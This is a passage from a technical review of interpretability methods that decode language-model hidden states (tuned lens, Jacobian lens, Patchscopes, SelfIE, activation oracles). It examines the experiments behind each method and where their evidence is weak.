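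Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity and train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each (about 66 million in total), which takes under an hour on eight GPUs. They compare the result with the projection by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability given to the true next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity across the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and it worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the projection had failed. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it also removed most of the projection's bias of 4 to 5 bits. Removing this bias helps users but is weak evidence about the states, because a well-chosen constant vector can correct the average output without using any information from the state.

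The lenses also work on layers they were not trained for. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied each layer's lens to every other layer and recorded the increase in prediction error, which they call the transfer penalty. The penalty was small between neighbouring layers. Across all pairs, its rank correlation with the similarity of the two layers' covariance matrices was −0.78, so a lens tended to transfer better between layers whose states vary in similar ways. This fits the view that $A_\ell$ corrects for drifting coordinates, although the penalty and the similarity both also change with the distance between layers, which would produce some correlation anyway. The penalty was larger when a lens trained on a layer with the two very large coordinates was applied to a layer without them than in the opposite direction.

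A lens also still works after its model is fine-tuned. One trained on LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence on general web text and no significant loss on conversations.

### Whether the lens uses what the model uses

A trained readout can predict the output from features that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the average change in its output when they erase that direction from the state:

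$$\sigma(v;f)=\mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big].$$

Here $r(h,v)$ replaces the state's value along $v$ with its average over the dataset. Setting the value to zero instead could damage the output merely because later steps depend on a large constant there. The procedure finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Each direction is then erased in the model itself, and the remaining layers are run.

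At layer 18 of the 24-layer Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but a small one on the model. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, at least at that depth.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tested whether the lens's output changes in the same way as the model's when a state is altered. The experiment, in Pythia 160M, replaced the state's components along its ten most influential directions with values from another text. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for direct projection through the unembedding. Weaker agreement at early layers would be expected if much of an early state affects the output only after further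 computation.

### Frequent words at the first layers

Gupta and colleagues found very common words in early tuned-lens readouts and interpreted them as the model's guesses. The KL loss could produce these words by itself.

Gupta and colleagues give three arguments that the dominance of common words in early layers is not an artefact of training the lens. One is that every layer's lens has the same loss, yet common words dominate only early on. But the loss favours common words only where the lens cannot do better, so this difference between layers would appear whether or not training caused it. They also show that each token's average probability under the lens matches its average in the model's final output, $\bar p$. But a lens that ignored its input and always returned $\bar p$ would match it perfectly.

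In a third, more direct test, they retrained the lens for the 32-layer Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, which they take as evidence that the states themselves favour it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the new loss is smallest when the lens gives "the" about a thousandth of its normal weight relative to other tokens, whatever the state contains. That "the" remained so common suggests that the lens could not reach this minimum. One likely reason is that the lens controls about 50,000 scores through only 4,096 coordinates, so raising the scores of other common words, which kept their full weight in the loss, may also have raised the score of "the".

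Gurnee and colleagues examined a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model. In the first third of the network, the lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Removing its constant vector, which is the same for every text, made the lens's readouts almost the same as the projection's, so that vector accounted for the lens's entire advantage in predicting the output. They describe this as "ignoring the input".

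This may not hold for every model. Pettyjohn and colleagues' rank-64 and full-rank lenses for GPT-2 disagree at layer 0, which would be unlikely if the full matrix were close to the identity there. Either way, the common words are the best prediction available to the lens, and their appearance doesn't show that the model has made a guess.

Gupta and colleagues also report that, in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, determiners such as "the" first become the readout's top token at about layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives don't until almost layer 20. The same fallback explains part of this gap, since a lens that often returns "the" at early layers will be right there whenever the answer is "the".

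Their best evidence for the lens comes from activation patching in the middle of the network. They took the state at the answer position of a sentiment question and put it in the same place in a multiple-choice exam question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D when the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it came from a later one. In three of four models, the switch happened near the layer where the valid answers became the lens's top tokens. Llama 3 8B was the exception. The lens therefore tracks when a model has narrowed down its options, but this happens well after the layers where common words dominate.

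### Averaging causal effects

The Jacobian lens starts from an intervention. Suppose someone adds a tiny vector $\varepsilon$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final state at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. To first order, the shift is

$$\Delta h_{L,t'}\approx\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\varepsilon.$$

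The matrix of derivatives is called the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final state changes with coordinate $j$ of the early one. Gurnee and colleagues average it:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

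The average covers all starting positions, all positions from there onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens from general text. It includes later positions so that the lens can pick up words the model might produce further ahead. Averaging over prompts removes effects specific to one context. For example, the direction for "spider" may push the model towards "eight" in a text about a spider's legs, but on average over many texts it should mostly push towards "spider".

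The relation to the projection is easiest to see at a single position, leaving attention aside. Each layer adds $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to the state, so by the chain rule the Jacobian is a product,

$$(I+F'_L)\cdots(I+F'_{\ell+1})(I+F'_\ell),$$

where $F'$ is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's addition. Setting every $F'$ to zero leaves the identity matrix $I$, and the lens becomes the vocabulary projection. The Jacobian lens thus keeps the part of the later computation that responds in proportion to the state. It has no constant vector, so unlike the tuned lens it cannot get common words from a learned constant.

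Causal effects can differ from fitted predictions. Suppose an early state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, which are always equal in ordinary text, and the later layers compute a word's score as $2a$ without using $b$. Regression could return $2a$, $a+b$ or $2b$, because all three fit the data perfectly. The score's derivatives are 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so they show that the model uses only $a$. However, averaging derivatives over contexts can hide effects. If a coordinate raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average derivative is zero.

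### Three readouts of the same states

In their appendices, Gurnee and colleagues compare the Jacobian lens with the projection and the tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt requires the model to work out "Mars" before it can answer "red". The Jacobian lens gives "color", then "Mars", then "red". The projection gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gives "red" from 38% onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

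Gurnee and colleagues say that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output. They attribute this to the same averaging as before, in which the lens predicts what kind of token will come and returns the most likely one of that kind. So when the lens gives "red" 38%, the model may not have found the answer yet, because the state may only indicate that a colour is needed, and red is a common colour.

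To measure this, they built six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They counted how often each lens put that word among its top $k$ tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the projection was modest on two-step facts and word associations, and large on translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and typos. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the intermediate words on the association and rhyme prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

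The ranking reverses when the score is agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens was worst, and through most of the network it diverged from the output even more than the projection did. Precision@1 would therefore rank these readouts in nearly the opposite order from a test of intermediate steps. Each set of prompts or scores favours the lens built for that purpose, so neither ranking is neutral.

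As a separate check, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the two-step prompts by removing each lens's direction for the intermediate word from the state. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either of the others. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate word for another along the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the answer to match the new word more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions. A lens built from derivatives should do well on these tests, but its derivatives are averaged over unrelated text, and it was not certain they would carry over to particular reasoning problems.

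The Jacobian lens does not solve the early-layer problem. In roughly the first third of the network, its readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, and its directions for different words collapse into a small subspace, so the lens can barely distinguish the words. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the states in these layers lack content the model could put into words, or whether they have such content but an average derivative across so many layers fails to find it.

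One of their experiments bears on this without using a lens. They replaced the embedding of a country's name with a weighted mix of two countries' embeddings, then measured where the resulting state lay between the states produced by each country alone. In early layers, the state shifted gradually as the weights changed. From about 38% of the depth, it jumped to one country or the other. The model's treatment of the input changes at about the depth where the readouts become clear. But the earlier states aren't empty, since the country began to appear in the Jacobian lens after a few layers when the name was unmixed.

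### Tests on open models

*JLence*, an independent programmer's reproduction, applies the method to four open models from 2024. It has had no peer review and compares the lens only with the projection. Its main prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and it records the rank of "Paris" in the whole vocabulary, counting from 0:

| Model | Rank with the Jacobian lens | Middle-layer rank with the projection |
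|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 2–4 at layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 11–61 at layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 |
| Gemma-2-2b (26 layers) | about 89 at layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 |
| Gemma-2-9b (42 layers) | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 |

In the smaller models, "Paris" appears at 25 to 30% of the depth, somewhat earlier than the results on Claude suggest. But "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" also appear in the middle layers. A rank of 89 could mean that the state indicates a European city, but not yet which one. Running the same prompt with a landmark in another country would help test this.

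*JLence* also found that, in parts of the larger models, the lens matched the model's next token more often than the projection did. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the lens matched it 10.7% of the time and the projection 2.7%. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the Jacobian lens did worst on this measure on Claude, so this part of the ranking may depend on the model.

The interventions gave mixed results. Exchanging the directions for France and China changed the model's answers about a country's capital, language, continent and currency together. In Qwen2.5-7B the exchange did not affect answers about Germany, but in Gemma-2-9b it also changed the answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. Gemma's direction for France seems to represent something closer to "European country". Removing the 40 strongest directions of the Jacobian lens from Gemma reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared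 with 31.8% for random directions, so these directions mattered only slightly more than random ones for reasoning in that model.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives a second example, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b. "Spiders" appears at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, while the projection shows "spider" only after layer 26. This result and the Gemma-2-9b result support the claim that the lens finds intermediate steps at earlier layers than the projection does, but both come from the middle of the network.

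### Steering without a readable token

All of these lenses describe a state by scoring vocabulary tokens, so they can miss information that the model uses but that produces no matching token. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage after asking either for the next word or for that word's part of speech. When asked for the next word, Claude continued with an adjective, but "adjective" appeared in the Jacobian lens only when Claude was asked for the part of speech. In a related test, they built a probe for past tense and removed the lens's directions from it. The probe still responded strongly to past-tense sentences, so the model had information about tense even though "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking.

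Experiments with function vectors, a kind of task vector, show that a state's unreadable content can control the output. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted these vectors for 12 tasks, such as forming plurals and naming capitals, on base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each vector is the average state at the last token over 15 inputs with worked examples of the task, minus the average over 15 prompts without examples. Nadaf added it to the last token's state in new prompts without examples. At the best layer and strength, past-tense vectors reached 82 to 98% accuracy and plural vectors 85 to 100%. The most successful vectors also worked on differently worded prompts with little loss of accuracy.

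For comparison, Nadaf applied the projection to the same kind of prompt without the vector and checked whether the correct answer was among the top ten tokens at any layer. With a threshold of 10% accuracy for both measures, 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model were steerable but not readable, and only three were readable but not steerable. The largest gap between the two accuracies was 91 percentage points. The vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while readable answers appeared only at layers 28 to 32.

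These measurements don't show that the answer was already present but unreadable, because the projection is applied to a run without the vector, in which the model may never have computed the answer. The scoring also differs. Steering usually counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the projection has to predict it as the next token.

Nadaf did repeat the projection after steering. In Mistral the answers became up to 91 points more readable, but in Llama and Gemma the readouts for these tasks barely changed. At the last layer the projection is the model's own output, so a correct next token would appear there. If the near-zero change extends to that layer, the steered Llama and Gemma models must be giving the answer after some other token, and the difference in scoring would explain part of the gap.

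A coordinate problem could also hide the answer. Nadaf tested for one with a simplified tuned lens that rescales and shifts each coordinate separately, fitted to the final state by least squares. It closed only one of 14 gaps (a different count from the 10 combinations above). But this lens cannot mix coordinates, so it could not undo even the quarter turn in the earlier cat and dog example. Chang and Bergen's measurements on GPT-2 suggest that real maps to the final layer include a lot of rotation. The test therefore rules out differences of scale and offset, but not rotation.

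A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Nadaf concludes that the information was present in nonlinear form in those cases, but such a network can also rotate coordinates, so a full linear map might have been enough. None of the decoders recovered the answer in the other five cases. These are the best candidates for content outside output-token space, but each task has only 60 to 95 word pairs for training and testing a probe.

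The function vectors also projected to incoherent tokens, even when their steering accuracy was over 90%. The same past-tense vector has to turn "walk" into "walked" and "sing" into "sang", so it can't contain any one answer. At most it could project to words about the task. The rotated vectors in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* did project to such words, which suggests that some of the incoherence comes from the coordinates the vectors are written in. The answer "walked" still becomes available only after later layers have combined the vector with "walk".

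## Patching a state into a second prompt

All the lenses so far either skip the layers between an early state and the output or replace them with a matrix, so they can miss answers that only those layers compute. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs those layers instead. It puts the early state into a second prompt by activation patching, which researchers had mostly used to find which states matter to an output.

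### Finding the states that matter

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an example of the older use. For example, a model might complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the prompt once and saves every hidden state. In a second run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Colosseum", and the probability of "Rome" falls, say from 0.80 to 0.05 (the numbers are invented). In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one saved state, such as the one after layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum". If the probability of "Rome" rises back to 0.60, that state carried most of the information the later layers use to predict it. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where the relevant information is.

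Each run produces one number, the probability of an answer that the experimenter chose beforehand. A high probability means that the state affects this output, but it doesn't show what the state contains. The name "Colosseum", the fact "in Rome" and a vague representation of "Italian landmark" could all raise the probability.

Decoding a state by patching it into a second prompt produces text, so researchers don't have to choose an answer in advance. But it doesn't test whether the model uses the decoded content in the first prompt. A state might produce "ancient amphitheatre" in the second prompt even if that description plays no part in predicting "Rome" in the first.

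### Four steps and nine settings

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call a patch set up in this way a Patchscope. It has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and save the state after layer $\ell$ at position $i$.
2. Transform the state with a mapping function $f$, if needed.
3. Run the target prompt up to layer $\ell^*$.
4. Overwrite the state at position $i^*$ with the transformed one, then run the remaining layers and generate text.

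The overwriting is a single assignment,

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}\leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $\bar h$ stands for the states in the target run. Four settings pick out the state to be read: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the model $M$ and the layer $\ell$. The other five determine how to read it:

- The target prompt $T$ supplies the question. "The capital of x is" asks for one fact, while "Tell me facts about x" asks for a description.
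- The target position $i^*$ is where the placeholder stands, here the letter "x". If the placeholder is the last token, the model computes the first word of its continuation directly from the patched state.
- The mapping function $f$ is usually the identity, which leaves the state unchanged.
- The target model $M^*$ is usually the same as $M$, but it can be a different one.
- The target layer $\ell^*$ fixes how many layers remain to work on the state.

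### One run in full

For one experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues built a target prompt from three randomly chosen names, each with a short description from Wikipedia. The prompt opens with "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with Samsung and a longer description of the company, and ends with an "x" that has no description. The pattern leads the model to write a colon and a description of whatever comes last.

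Suppose the source prompt is "Paris Hilton" and the model is the 40-layer Vicuna 13B from 2023. The experimenter runs Vicuna on the name and saves the state at its last token after layer 5, then runs Vicuna on the target prompt. After five layers, the state at "x" represents a letter at the end of a list, and the patch replaces it with the saved state. Layers 6 to 40 run as usual. Attention at this position can still draw on the entries for Syria, DiCaprio and Samsung, so the model follows their format. It writes a colon and then "Socialite and television personality", one token at a time, with the patch still in place.

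The experimenter trained nothing for this. The decoder is Vicuna itself, and the only thing to design was a line of text.

### Older methods as special cases

Several methods that look unrelated turn out to be Patchscopes with particular settings:

| Method | Target prompt | Target layer | Mapping function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | Any | Last | Identity |
| Least-squares map to the final layer | Any | Last | Fitted matrix |
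| Tuned lens | Any | Last | Trained affine map |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt plus noise | Same as source | Identity |
| Attention knockout | Source prompt | Several | Zero |

The target prompt makes no difference in the first three rows because the patch is at the last layer, after which only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. Both treat each position separately, so no other token can affect the result. The Jacobian lens, which came two years later, also fits this pattern, with the averaged Jacobian as the mapping function. Attention knockout, in the last row, inserts zeros instead of a saved state to test what the model can no longer do without that part of the computation.

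Pal and colleagues came closest to the new use. Besides fitting linear maps to predict later tokens, they inserted states into fixed prompts, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and into prompts with embeddings they had trained. A probe doesn't fit the scheme, because it assigns a label without running a model a second time.

This notation makes untried combinations easy to spot, though Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't count it as a contribution in itself. Earlier work had mostly patched a state back into the same model on the same prompt, so nobody had explored what a freely chosen target prompt could extract.

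### What the remaining layers add

A matrix can rotate, stretch and combine the coordinates of a state, but some simple readings are beyond it. Suppose an early state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each either 1 or −1. The word is "cat" when they agree and "dog" when they differ, and all four states are equally common. Any matrix gives $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ opposite scores, although both mean "cat". The least-squares solution is the zero matrix, and with a constant added it returns an even split between the two words for every state. A feed-forward network with two units has no such trouble. It can compute

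$$\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)=|a+b|,$$

which is 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". A Patchscope has dozens of trained layers available for steps like this. Yom Din and colleagues' partial replacements in GPT-2 already suggested that such steps matter.

The target prompt also lets the experimenter use one decoder for many questions. To read a country's largest city and then its currency from its hidden state, the experimenter using a Patchscope rewrites the target prompt, whereas a linear method needs a new matrix for each relation.

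Moving the state also cuts it off from its source. In the original run, layers 6 to 40 could still have read "Paris" from the earlier position. The target prompt contains no "Paris", so whatever distinguishes the socialite from the hotel chain must already have been in the state at the last token after layer 5. (One layer earlier, the same procedure gives "Hotel and resorts company".)

The state did not necessarily contain everything in the description. It may have identified only the person, with the later layers supplying "socialite" from what Vicuna learned in training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the state. It takes separate experiments to establish how much of an answer the decoder contributes and whether it sometimes invents one.

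### Choosing the target layer

Patching a state in at the layer it came from ($\ell^*=\ell$) requires no fitted map, because the state is already in the coordinates the next layer was trained on. For example, layer 6 was trained on the output of layer 5.

Patching works less well when $\ell^*$ is larger. When the source and target layers are both 5 or 6, Vicuna describes Paris Hilton as a socialite. At layer 7 the description becomes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and at layer 10 it is "x is a placeholder".

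This happens because the patch replaces the state at "x" after layer $\ell^*$ but leaves the states at that position in earlier layers unchanged. When the model computes a later token, attention in layers 1 to $\ell^*$ reads the states of an ordinary "x", and attention reads states that represent Paris Hilton only from layer $\ell^*+1$ onward. The first generated token is unaffected because the model computes it from the patched state. In this prompt, though, that token is usually just the colon, so the problem affects nearly the whole description.

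Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. In their Vicuna 13B examples, it also begins at layer 7 for Dwayne Johnson, appears only at layer 10 for James Bond, and doesn't appear by layer 10 for Queen Victoria. None of their six Pythia 12B examples shows it, and they leave open why some models are more susceptible.

It's odd that the description flips when only one or two more of the 40 layers can attend to the "x". One possible explanation is that the model identifies names mostly in its first few layers. After seven layers of attending to the "x" beside it, a new token may represent "x" as the subject before it can attend to the patched state.

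These runs don't isolate the cause, because the source and target layers rise together. The phrase "x is a placeholder" is very unlikely to have come from the name, but a vaguer or wrong description might reflect a change in the source state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues varied the two layers separately on the 28-layer GPT-J, with target prompts that asked for facts such as a country's largest city. Success was highest when both layers were in the early-to-middle range and lower for late target layers.

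They attribute this to the placeholder too, since they counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens. But late target layers also leave the model less computation to produce the answer. A state patched in at layer 25 of 28 has only three layers left to map a country to a city. Scoring only the first generated token would remove the contamination but not this limitation, so it would help separate the two effects.

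Early-to-middle target layers also worked best in a second experiment. Vicuna 13B often fails to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", even when it can name the company and the company's CEO in answer to separate questions. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the state at the end of this phrase, where the model may have worked out "Microsoft", and patched it in at the word "of" after "The current CEO". The best target layers were 6 to 16. They suggest that later layers fail because the model has already processed the request for a CEO and can no longer combine it with the company.

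Target layers at or below the source layer also did better on average. Patching below the source layer sends the state through some layers twice. In a 40-layer model, a state taken from layer 20 and patched in at layer 8 goes through 52 layers in total. This can make content readable, but the decoder may also compute something that the original run never would have.

The patch solved 50% of the 46 test questions, compared with about 20% for the model without it. But a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer produced the answer, which allows up to 1,600 attempts per question. The experimenters also knew where each question divided into its two parts. The result shows that the network often contains the right intermediate state somewhere, but it's a poor estimate of how often a user would find that state.

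### Patching into a larger model

The target model can be larger than the source model, which might help if the smaller one holds information that it can't express well. The two models' states usually differ in width and always differ in coordinates, so the mapping function can't be the identity. Vicuna 7B has states of 4,096 numbers and Vicuna 13B has states of 5,120, so an affine map between two of their layers has about 21 million entries.

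Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted maps between models on 10,000 text samples, in the same way as maps between layers of one model. Each output coordinate is a regression with 4,097 coefficients and fewer than 2.5 observations per coefficient. Their target prompt makes the model repeat the placeholder's content as its next token, and they measured how well patching into this prompt recovered next-token predictions. Precision@1 reached about 0.7 from Vicuna 7B to 13B and about 0.8 from the smaller to the larger Pythia model.

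Patching into an early layer of the larger model worked best, and pairs of layers at matching depths did better than neighbouring pairs. Both figures are for the best pairs of layers, so they are weak evidence about early source layers. The fitted map could also have produced some of the predictions itself, as a map within one model can.

Patching from Vicuna 7B into 13B generally produced better descriptions of both famous and obscure names than patching 7B into itself. The 7B states may contain more information than the 7B model can express, or the 13B model may simply have stored more information about the people whose names it identifies. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model produced better descriptions than the 12B model, and patching into the larger model did not improve the descriptions by a comparable amount.

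The models in each pair belong to the same family and share a tokenizer and much of their training. Ghandeharioun and colleagues leave patching between families for future work. It may be possible even between very different models, since Merullo and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model can produce captions from an image model's states passed through a linear map.

### SelfIE and the problem of scale

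In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed nearly the same method at the same time, mainly on the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Their target prompt is a request to summarise a message, with five placeholders where the message should be. They overwrite all five placeholders at layer 3 with the same state, whichever layer that state came from. This leaves only three layers in which later tokens can read the original placeholders.

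The drawback is a mismatch of coordinates, because layer 4 now receives states from, say, layer 60. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the residual stream keeps a unified representation across layers, since each layer only adds to it. Belrose and colleagues' covariance measurements on Pythia suggest that this holds only roughly, and better between nearby layers.

They also propose a way to tell which words of a description depend on the state. For each generated token $t_i$, they compare its probability with and without the patch, given the same target prompt $I$ and the same preceding words:

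$$P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i},\,h)-P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i}).$$

Suppose the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". "Everest" should score high, because nothing in the target prompt suggests it. "Tourist attraction" may score low because the words "Mount Everest" already make it likely, even though the state may well have encoded it too. A high score is therefore good evidence that a word depends on the state, but a low score is hard to interpret.

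To check the method against known answers, Chen and colleagues used short descriptions of scenes from text games, in which objects change condition as the player acts. They patched in the hidden state from the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible conditions. Accuracy was between 60 and 80%, rose with the source layer, and was about the same as that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so the patched state can have added little information where accuracy was lowest.

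Untrained decoding of this kind is fragile. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) scaled one vector to three different lengths and patched each version into Llama-3.3-70B. The model described it first as a small hill, then as a device that reports events, then as a formal meeting. The vector actually responded to code that handles events such as a mouse click. Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a striking case, but it illustrates a general danger because the wrong descriptions were as fluent as the right ones.

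The wording of the target prompt matters too. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports an attempt to recover the topic of scientific documents from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, using a state averaged over each document. When the target prompt was a question about the document's topic, the model's output was that the document was empty. When the prompt was the start of a scientific abstract, the model's continuation carried some topic information. Even with the best settings found, which used the state from layer 15, the signal was weak and 100 of 500 outputs collapsed into repetition. Averaging over a whole document may have blurred the state, so this is a harder test than reading a single name.

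### Training the mapping or the decoder

Pepper and colleagues' remedy is to train the mapping function and leave the model alone. Their simplest version is

$$f(h)=\alpha h+b,$$

with one number $\alpha$ and one constant vector $b$, or 4,097 trained values in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B. They insert $f(h)$ in place of the placeholder's embedding, before the first layer. No untouched state of the placeholder then remains for later tokens to read, which removes the contamination completely.

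The training data are vectors with known descriptions. In one set, each vector is the layer 19 state for "Tell me about" followed by one of about 50,000 Wikipedia topics, minus the average over topics. Accuracy is the share of topics held out of training for which the generated description was closer to the correct topic than to any other. With six attempts per vector, the untrained method scored 1.3%, the simple map 79.4%, and a full matrix with a constant 93.7%.

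Most of the improvement in training loss came from the constant $b$. In a comparison on a different set of vectors, it accounted for about 85% of the gain. Patching in $b$ without a state produces a generic description in the style of the training labels, so part of its contribution is format. But $b$ is the same for every topic, so it can't account for differences between topics. The 79.4% must therefore depend on differences between the states, which the frozen model could hardly use until $b$ had moved the states to a suitable place.

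LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the decoder instead. They collected states from a model that was following an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to answer questions about those states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents this as a solution to a basic weakness of Patchscopes, whose patched prompts are unlike anything the model saw in training. It remains unclear how well the decoder can answer questions about kinds of states that were not in its training set.

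Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened that training set to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after the given states. Their open-weight oracles add the state to the placeholder's own state $h_{i^*}$ instead of overwriting it:

$$h_{i^*}' = h_{i^*}+\lVert h_{i^*}\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

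The inserted vector $v$ always gets the length of the state already there, so its scale needs no tuning for each source. The placeholder's content stays in the sum, but the decoder has learned in training what the placeholder is for. The oracles did well on seven kinds of yes-or-no question left out of training, while the untrained models scored near chance. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the untrained models scored low more because of the prompt format than because of a real inability, which agrees with the "empty" documents in Qwen3-4B.

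A retrained decoder isn't always better than a trained mapping. Pepper and colleagues trained a small oracle on their Wikipedia topics. With a single attempt each, the oracle identified 81.6% of the topics and the full matrix identified 82.9%. The mapping also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the same model produces and decodes the state.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, refined the method on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Runs that replaced the placeholder's embedding did clearly worse than runs that added the state after the second layer, although they did not compare the two formally. They suggest that the first layer changes the coordinates far more than the later ones do. Chang and Bergen's rotation measurements on GPT-2 support this. Pepper and colleagues insert the state at the embedding without this problem, perhaps because their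 trained constant compensates for part of the change.

### Which layers these decoders read

The designs differ in where they take states from, and few of them were built with early layers in mind:

| Design | States come from | Insertion point | Result by source layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfIE (Chen and colleagues) | Various layers | Layer 3 of 80 | Accuracy on object states rises with depth |
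| Trained mappings (Pepper and colleagues) | Layer 19 for topics; all 32 layers for feature vectors | Embedding | One mapping works across all layers |
| LatentQA | Around half depth | After the first layer | Half depth best |
| Activation Oracles (Karvonen and colleagues) | 25, 50 and 75% of depth | After the second layer | Much worse at 0 and 10% |
| Improved oracles (Bauer and colleagues) | Layers 21 to 25 of 36 | After the second layer | Layer 22 the best single layer |

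The feature vectors in the second row come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break states down into many directions, each ideally standing for one concept. Pepper and colleagues tested a description by having the model write texts that fit it and checking whether those texts activated the feature. Descriptions from a single mapping trained on features from every layer passed this test 65.7% of the time, compared with 64.7% for separate mappings for each layer and 41.0% for the untrained method.

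This surprised Pepper and colleagues, and it seems at odds with the drift in coordinates. They suggest that the constant may instead work mostly as a general prompt to describe something, which would help equally at any layer. The scores are also averages over all 32 layers, and a clean feature direction is easier to describe than a full state that mixes many such directions.

They did test full states, on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*. The trained mapping produced the missing name (here, "Plato") for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% for the untrained method. Ten descriptions were generated at each of 20 positions in each of 32 layers, and a question counted as a success if the name appeared in any of these 6,400 descriptions. The success rate is therefore weak evidence about any one layer.

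Karvonen and colleagues tested early layers most directly. Their oracles answered yes-or-no questions about equally well from states at 25, 33, 50, 66 and 75% of the depth, although they had never trained on the 33% and 66% layers. The answers were substantially worse at 0 and 10%, likely because these states contain less of the relevant information and because they differ from anything in the oracle's training data, according to Karvonen and colleagues. The good results at 33 and 66% don't rule out the second explanation, because both depths lie between layers the oracle had been trained on. They did not train an oracle on states from the first tenth of the network, which would help to separate the two explanations.

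## Estimating the next token by patching

Most of the patched readouts so far are free-text descriptions, which are hard to score on the same scale as a vocabulary projection or a fitted map. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also designed a Patchscope that outputs a single token. This let them compare patching with the other decoders by how often each matched the model's own next-token prediction on the same texts.

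### A prompt that asks for repetition

The target prompt is a list of random tokens, with a random length from one to ten. Every token except the last is followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, as in "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ...; tokk". The last token is the placeholder, where the experimenter patches in the saved state at the layer it came from. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this the token-identity Patchscope.

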